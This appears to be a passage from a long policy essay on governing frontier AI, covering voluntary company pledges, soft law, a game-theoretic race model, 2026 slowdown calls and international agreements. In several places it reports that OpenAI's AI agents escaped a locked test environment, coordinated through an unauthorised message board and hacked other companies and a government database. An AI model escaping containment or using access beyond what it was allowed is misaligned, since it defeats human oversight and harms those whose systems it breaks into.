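From 2023, governments asked AI companies for more specific promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well sixteen companies had kept eight of these promises. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a finished model, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

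These scores probably understate what the companies did. A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish any. Companies also have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Even so, all sixteen companies published what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing safety information with the government. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders had no better evidence.

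Pledges to publish something are easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Even published frameworks are only loosely binding. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can revise the document whenever it likes. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first, which openly makes its restraint depend on that of its rivals.

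Most of the evidence from 2026 shows AI companies retreating from their ethical commitments. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, describes a July index for which seven experts graded nine companies. The index found companies reversing bans on military use and abandoning red lines. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on AI. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported the same trend that week, probably from the same index, so the two articles should not count as independent findings.

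*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February under competitive pressure. But it also reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August after researchers rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for hacking under the company's own framework. Some business customers lost access in the middle of a task. Voss writes for a minor news site, so the report of the pause needs confirmation. If it is accurate, a voluntary pledge led OpenAI to halt major work and disrupt customers, at least for a while.

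Newer pledges try to bring in outsiders. In September 2026, amid their own calls for a slowdown, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on American stockbrokers' self-regulating body. On 29 September, six companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January, after the companies have hired outside auditors. The 2023 commitments had no auditors or deadlines of this kind, so it should be much easier to tell whether companies keep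 the new ones.

### The case for soft law

Marchant, whose account of the pacing problem blames slow institutions, thinks soft law is the best available response. His Carnegie Council essay, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), argues that guidelines and private standards are quicker to write than statutes and easier to drop if they fail, and that they can apply across borders. Legislation can take a very long time. Marchant recalls people insisting fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, yet when he wrote the essay the United States still had no law specific to it.

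He does not claim that most soft law works. With Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez he compiled a database of 634 AI programs, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. The more effective programs had legitimacy and some indirect form of enforcement. His best example is stem cell research, where the leading journals publish work only from scientists who can show they follow agreed standards. Insurers can similarly refuse to cover companies that ignore a guideline, and courts can hold those companies liable for the damage.

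The usual reply is that soft law fails when breaking it is profitable, and Marchant concedes much of this. He writes that guidelines work best when companies already have a reason to follow them, such as making their products work together. It is harder to get companies to give up something profitable, like techniques for manipulating users. In a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty can come from anyone as long as it is large enough to deter defection. For a biologist, losing access to the best journals is about large enough. An AI company can do without journals, and if it expects superintelligence to bring it enormous profits or power, bad publicity will be a small penalty by comparison.

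Insurance could cost a company more, but it depends on hard law, because insurers worry about liability only where a court can order someone to pay. Soft law therefore suits testing methods, incident reports and other duties that cost little relative to a company's revenue, but it is a poor way to make a company or a state give up a lead in AI.

### Known principles, missing institutions

Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes him as saying that the world needs "institutions capable of putting these principles into practice", particularly international ones. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) adds that he asked for shared standards,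 independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy for harm.

The record on company pledges mostly supports him. The companies had signed commitments that nobody was responsible for checking. But if Mittelstadt is right, institutions would have to do more than apply principles that everyone already understands. An ethics committee also has to decide what a principle means in a hard case, and its members may disagree. One of the Pope's principles, that machines are tools and not persons, is still disputed, as he acknowledged when he warned against proposals to give AI systems rights.

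His call for international institutions is also the hardest to meet. The NIH could withhold American grants and the court in Shenzhen could imprison a Chinese scientist, but each relied on the power of a single state. The White House Accord is also limited to one country, since all six signatories are American companies.

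## Can one country's rules stop research that continues elsewhere?

Even if Congress replaced the White House Accord with a statute, the statute would not bind the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance in China. This is the problem described in premise 2. How much it matters depends on how easily research can avoid a national rule and how much frontier research the rule covers to begin with.

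### Ways around a national rule

The simplest way for one country's rules to fail is for rivals elsewhere to continue the research, which can happen without anyone breaking a law or crossing a border. Earlier in 2026 Amodei wrote that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop.

People and companies can also move. In 2001, while the US government was deciding whether to fund research on human embryonic stem cells, the biologist Roger Pedersen left San Francisco for Cambridge in England, where the law was more permissive. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A frontier developer would find it harder to move because it needs enormous data centres, but it can rent those abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba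 and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export rules kept out of China.

Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, can weaken a country's rules even if no researcher or company moves abroad. A country may forbid its own companies to build a model while its residents run a foreign one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American laboratories and policymakers worry about China partly because open-weight models there are closing the gap. But publication spreads only what somebody has already built, so it undermines rules against misuse sooner than it undermines a ban on superintelligence.

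A government afraid of losing ground to other countries may also relax its own rules, so that the research continues at home with fewer restrictions. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Three days later he signed one about removing barriers to American leadership in the field.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition could make AI developers careless. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability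 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill if µ is 1, but only a tenth of that gap if µ is 10.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

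Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so the risk of disaster is

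1 − s = 1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 1, its formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
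| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. The one exception is that extra teams make the race safer when µ is large and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

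The finding about knowledge doesn't count against inspections, because the teams in the model learn about each other's capability, not their precautions. An inspector would report on the precautions, which would make a team's promise to take them more believable.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that precautions slow a company down. OpenAI's experience supports this assumption. Liu (2026), in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, a Chinese-language article for the business outlet Yicai, reports the company's estimate that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that caution can also help a company compete. He writes that when recruits tell a rival they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rival almost always becomes more interested in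 that practice. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes leading a poor way to spread caution, since rivals copy the racing too, and he considers Anthropic's standard of caution far too low.

The model also assumes a single winner, whose success or failure determines the whole outcome. So far, AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, although a system that could rapidly improve itself might end that. In the model, the teams also choose only once, cannot make a deal, and have no government above them.

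Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a law that binds only some of the teams, but their model can be extended to include one. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, and a reliable law holds one of them to total safety. The other team's best reply is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can now win without taking as much risk. It wins two races in three, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The restrained team also does better, succeeding in a third of races instead of a quarter.

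If a law binds only one of five teams, the other four still race each other, and the risk falls only from 80% to 75%. If it binds four of the five, the risk falls to 23%. On these assumptions, a national rule can greatly reduce the risk even though research continues elsewhere, as long as it covers most of the leading developers and the others believe it will hold.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

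On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. Under the conditions quoted by Goldstein (2026) in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought the temptation to cheat would be enormous, because anyone who carried on in secret could take the lead. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

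A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison puts the number of signatures at 1,324. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. A report from the Washington think tank IFP found that the letter gave little justification for its claims, and that "pacing" could mean many things, including policies under which AI would still improve much faster than it does today.

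On 12 September Amodei asked for an immediate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he promised one step that did not depend on anyone else, giving outside evaluators roughly the access that Anthropic's employees have. Shared limits on the speed of progress would need other companies in democratic countries to join, and help from governments because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. A worldwide limit would require China's agreement and a way to verify compliance.

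Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. On slowing or stopping development, though, OpenAI promised only to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when that should happen. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" without adding conditions or commitments. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed "more cautiously", according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). So only two of the four leaders promised to do something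 regardless of what the others did, and they promised only to let outsiders watch. That may make a later slowdown easier to trust, but it does not itself slow development.

Objections to Amodei's plan came within days. Trump rejected it as a gift to China, and on 14 September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). Two weeks later his White House signed its accord with the companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the plan would concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic.

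*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises an objection similar to premise 4, on a smaller scale. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them severely. Karpf also noted that Amodei, despite his worries, had not delayed Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

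### Who has slowed down since

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei's essay appeared. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, confirms the August pause that Voss reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and concern about Astra's hacking abilities. Liu writes that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Altman expected the pause to delay later models, but not the next one. Some commenters Liu quotes were suspicious, because outsiders cannot easily tell a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly.

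Anthropic followed in November. It had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will also test a 14-day wait before using any model that advances the frontier to help build better ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Musk and Hassabis do not appear to have announced anything similar.

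A six-week delay in training may delay dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's postponement delays them by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. If companies kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that what Anthropic has done alone has a small effect compared with what it wants everyone to do.

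So both companies accepted a delay without waiting for a rival to match it, which we would not expect in a strict prisoner's dilemma. But the delays were short enough that neither company was likely to fall far behind, and both want rivals to join them in any longer one. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has described to his staff three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

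### How far one government's power reaches

The companies that argued about this in September are American or, like Google DeepMind, belong to an American company. A US law would cover them all, so the United States is closer to the case in which a law binds four teams out of five than to the case in which it binds one. The US government can also act quickly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, which affected users all over the world.

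The US government has power over the hardware too. Goldstein names Nvidia, AMD and Intel, all American, as the leading suppliers of AI chips, although TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing. Anthropic wants the US government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China, and IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and on the machines that make them. They argue that a bigger lead would give the United States more time to be careful. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, export controls could weaken a rival or remove it from the race, but they could also increase enmity, which makes the remaining teams more reckless.

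A national slowdown can therefore hold back the frontier for roughly as long as the country's lead lasts. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. American law alone could achieve most of the needed reduction in risk if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, premise 3 holds, at least for China.

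Governments without frontier AI companies can still influence foreign ones through trade. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become global standards without a treaty. A foreign company follows the rules because it wants to sell to Europeans, and then often applies them everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. Bradford thinks this happens when a regulator has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. The rules must also concern something that cannot move away, such as consumers, and the product must be hard to divide into European and non-European versions. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, for instance, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide.

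Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Training a model is so expensive that nobody wants to train a separate one for Europe, so a European rule about training data or testing could shape the model everybody uses. But companies can choose where to release a model. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next model that handled both images and text from the EU, because it found European regulation too unpredictable. The EU's AI Act also largely exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. A laboratory that built a very powerful system and used it only for its own research would have little reason to fear losing European customers. The Brussels effect is therefore a good reason to doubt premise 2 for product safety standards, but a weak reason to doubt it for a ban on superintelligence.

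### When restraint depends on trust

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she points out that the winner of an ordinary arms race gets a weapon that threatens other people. If advanced AI is likely to escape its makers' control, the winner dies along with the loser, so a state has no reason to race even if its rival does. She also lists valuable technologies that people have held back from, including human cloning and some uses of genetic engineering. None of these offered a country as much power as AI might, so they are better evidence that restraint is possible than that it is likely with AI.

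Between Grace's extreme case and the prisoner's dilemma lies the stag hunt. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Applied to AI, with the payoffs that follow from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, one state's results look like this:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
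|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 5 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

Since each state does best by matching its rival, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, a state does better to restrain when

5p > 3p + (1 − p),

that is, when p is above one third. Restraint does not require much trust with these numbers, but it requires more if being left behind is worse. If restraining alone is worth −5 instead of 0, p has to be above three quarters.

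Trust also gets harder as more developers join. Suppose a laboratory has four rivals, and any one of them can undo everyone's restraint by racing. If the rivals decide independently, each would need to be about 76% likely to hold back for the chance that all four do so to reach even the easier threshold of one third.

Much of the activity of 2026 can be understood as an attempt to raise these probabilities. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. Evaluators inside a company could give its competitors some reason to believe what it says about how fast it is developing AI. States that expect to deal with each other for years can also build trust by showing restraint when the other side does.

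None of this helps if one side prefers to race while the other holds back. In September Trump treated a slowdown as a concession to China, which fits the prisoner's dilemma, though by November he was talking about joint guardrails. Lifland proposes a way to find out what China prefers. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. It would have given up part of its lead, and the longer it took to tell that China was still racing, the larger that part would be.

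## What do existing international commitments on AI require?

Lifland's plan depends on a deal between the United States and China, and both governments have already signed some statements about AI. In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, they and 26 other countries recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but promised little beyond more talks. The same year, the G7 countries wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused. Several more commitments have followed, and they differ in whether they are binding, whether anyone checks compliance, whether a breach is penalised, and whether the United States and China take part.

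| Commitment | Legally binding? | Who checks? | Penalty? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Council of Europe convention (2024)** | Yes, for parties that ratify, once in force | A conference of the parties and national oversight bodies | No | Signed, not ratified | No |
| **UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025)** | No | Nobody | No | UN member, but opposed the panel | UN member |
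| **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026)** | No | Nobody | No | No | No |
| **US–China incident channel (September 2026)** | No | Nobody | No | Yes | Yes |
| **White House Accord (September 2026)** | No | Auditors whom the companies hire | No legal penalty | Yes, with six companies | No |
| **Paris declaration (November 2026)** | No | National authorities and independent evaluators | No | No | No |

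This record supports premise 4 less than it seems to. No government has promised in any of these agreements to limit the training of AI models, so the record can't yet show whether governments would keep or break such a promise.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It was the first legally binding international agreement on AI. A state that signs a treaty takes on its duties only after ratifying it, and ratification usually requires approval at home. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

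In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did 20 months after the convention opened for signature. The convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. The United States signed on the first day, under Biden, but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

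The convention covers uses of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments must follow its rules in their own work. For private firms, each party may either apply the convention's duties or take other appropriate measures (European Commission, 2025). Norway chose to apply the duties and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations through the AI Act, so its ratification adds little to what companies there already have to do. Any penalty would also come from the AI Act, under which the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Parties to the convention are supposed to settle disputes with each other by negotiation.

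The convention's exclusions matter more for frontier AI. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with people's rights. The convention therefore probably wouldn't cover a laboratory that trained a very powerful model and kept it for its own research, and the AI Act largely wouldn't either. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who found the principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anybody could enforce them.

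The convention's drafters wanted to protect people from harms such as a public authority using a biased system to make decisions about them, so it is a little unfair to judge the convention by whether it could stop a dangerous training run. A conference where governments examine each other's records is a normal way to supervise a human rights treaty.

### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's risks and benefits without recommending policies, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss what to do. Neither body can make rules or inspect laboratories. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the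 United States was one of two countries that voted against the appointments.

The panel can still give governments a shared account of what has happened. In September it published a brief on OpenAI's July incident. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described how the escaped agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they hacked Hugging Face. The General Assembly was opening at the time, and 128 of the 194 speeches in its main debate mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

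The UN Security Council can order states to act and can impose sanctions. On 23 September, France chaired the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. But the Council meeting was a briefing, so it placed no duties on anyone, and the United States and China can each veto any resolution that would impose them.

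### The Call for Control and the Paris declaration

Two days before that briefing, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories include leaders from Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The leaders describe the testing as mandatory, but the Call does not oblige any of them to pass a law requiring it.

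Their most ambitious request is for UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That covers rule-making and part of verification, but not enforcement. If a developer crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting of states and leave any sanctions to them, as nuclear inspectors do. A threshold based on capability would avoid the problem that Kaplan revealed with California's compute threshold. But somebody would have to test the models to know that one had crossed it, and the developers with the most capable models are mainly in two countries that did not sign.

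Seven weeks later, on 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris declaration. The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The next day's list, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine states:

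- Bahrain
- Canada
- Finland
- France
- Japan
- the Netherlands
- Norway
- Sierra Leone
- the United Kingdom

It also lists nine companies, because the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appears. The nine are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

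The companies promised to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promised to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use, a stage the Council of Europe convention largely exempts. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker, since it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices.

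Signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. What this requires depends on the country, since developers in the EU already have duties under the AI Act but a country without standards for frontier models gives them nothing to comply with. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. They recognised the value of sharing information about incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, but did not commit to doing either.

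The French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks force, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The wording on verification also seems to have been unsettled. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian copy omits it from the same sentence.

### The White House Accord

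Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, but they had already signed the White House Accord in September, along with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams by 31 December and to hire outside auditors.

A company that broke the Accord would face no legal penalty under it, but would have good reason to worry about the government's reaction. Two weeks before the signing, Trump wrote on Truth Social that his administration already had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and named Amodei. Roytburg (2026) recalls in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had held up the release of its Mythos model. The six companies therefore probably take the Accord more seriously than they would a similar promise to a foreign government.

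This kind of pressure depends on the president. An administration could overlook a breach by a company it likes, or punish a company it dislikes for something unrelated to safety. The Accord also doesn't restrain anyone in China. It could still help with a later treaty, because a government that promises another country to limit its own companies needs to know what those companies are doing. The auditors might provide that information, if the government and a foreign rival both came to trust them.

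### What Trump and Xi have said and agreed

Trump opposes an international regulator for AI. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He compared people who warn about AI to people who warned about global warming, and said he would not "stifle growth" of something he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. At the Security Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accepted that countries would discuss AI but said these discussions "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

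China's ambassador took the opposite position at the same meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Beijing has favoured a global body for some time, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hoped to base in Shanghai. A body in which every state has a vote would suit China because it could expect support from many developing countries, and because American export controls would look more isolated. But China signed neither the September Call nor the Paris declaration.

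Trump objects to global governance, but he made a deal with China four days after his UN speech. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a dialogue on AI for November and an agreement on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's one-page statement gave few details. Neither government seems to have said publicly what counts as an incident, or how soon one side would have to tell the other about it.

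Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and accounts of the meeting differ. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account records no reply from Trump and no agreement on AI. The only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

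Bessent described a more definite result the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Trump's own phrase, "joint guardrails", is too vague to show what they agreed. *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that he warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

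Both accounts show, at most, that the two leaders favour human control in general terms. The United States says this extends to military decisions, but China's official account does not mention military AI. Even if Bessent is right, the agreement would not limit how powerful either country's AI becomes. The word "involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is arguably involved. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

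The US and Chinese governments do not seem to have settled on a name for the technology. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, Xinhua's English account of Shenzhen still called it artificial intelligence.

### Why coordination stops there

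This is partly because governments disagree about the danger. A leader who calls the existential threat from AI a "hoax", as Trump did in September, will expect a limit on development to do more harm than good. The UN secretary-general, by contrast, named runaway AI that month as one of three existential threats. Xi talks about safety risks and human control, but it is hard for anyone outside the Chinese government to tell how much growth or military advantage he would give up to reduce those risks. As in the games described earlier, two governments can keep racing even if only one of them is unworried.

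Rivalry makes it hard for the United States and China to act even on a fear they share. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The dispute was still unresolved when the leaders parted (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He also said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. If China succeeds, the United States will have less to offer or threaten in a negotiation.

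Governments are especially reluctant to limit anything with military value. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's, so limiting what models can do would also limit weapons. The Council of Europe convention avoids this problem by leaving out defence. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement addresses it directly, but constrains only how armed forces make decisions. A rival could not tell from watching an attack whether a person had approved it.

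Limits on AI capability would require inspections, but neither the United States nor China has much reason to welcome the other's inspectors. An inspector checking a training run might also learn how a developer trains its models or where its security is weak. No existing commitment gives one country the right to send inspectors into another's data centres. The commitments leave checking to national authorities, evaluators whose access the companies help decide, or auditors the companies hire. These arrangements may be adequate for a domestic safety standard, but they would give China little assurance about an American laboratory, and the United States even less about a Chinese one.

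Some countries build no frontier models and do not want to depend on those that do. They saw how quickly access can end when the June order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. The September signatories asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for every region to have its own scientific capacity. Several companies that signed in Paris, including France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, are local alternatives to American suppliers. A deal between Washington and Beijing might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but these countries could still see it as two suppliers dividing the market. They want a global institution because it would give them a say, while Trump rejects one largely because it would give other countries influence over American AI.

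### The case for small steps

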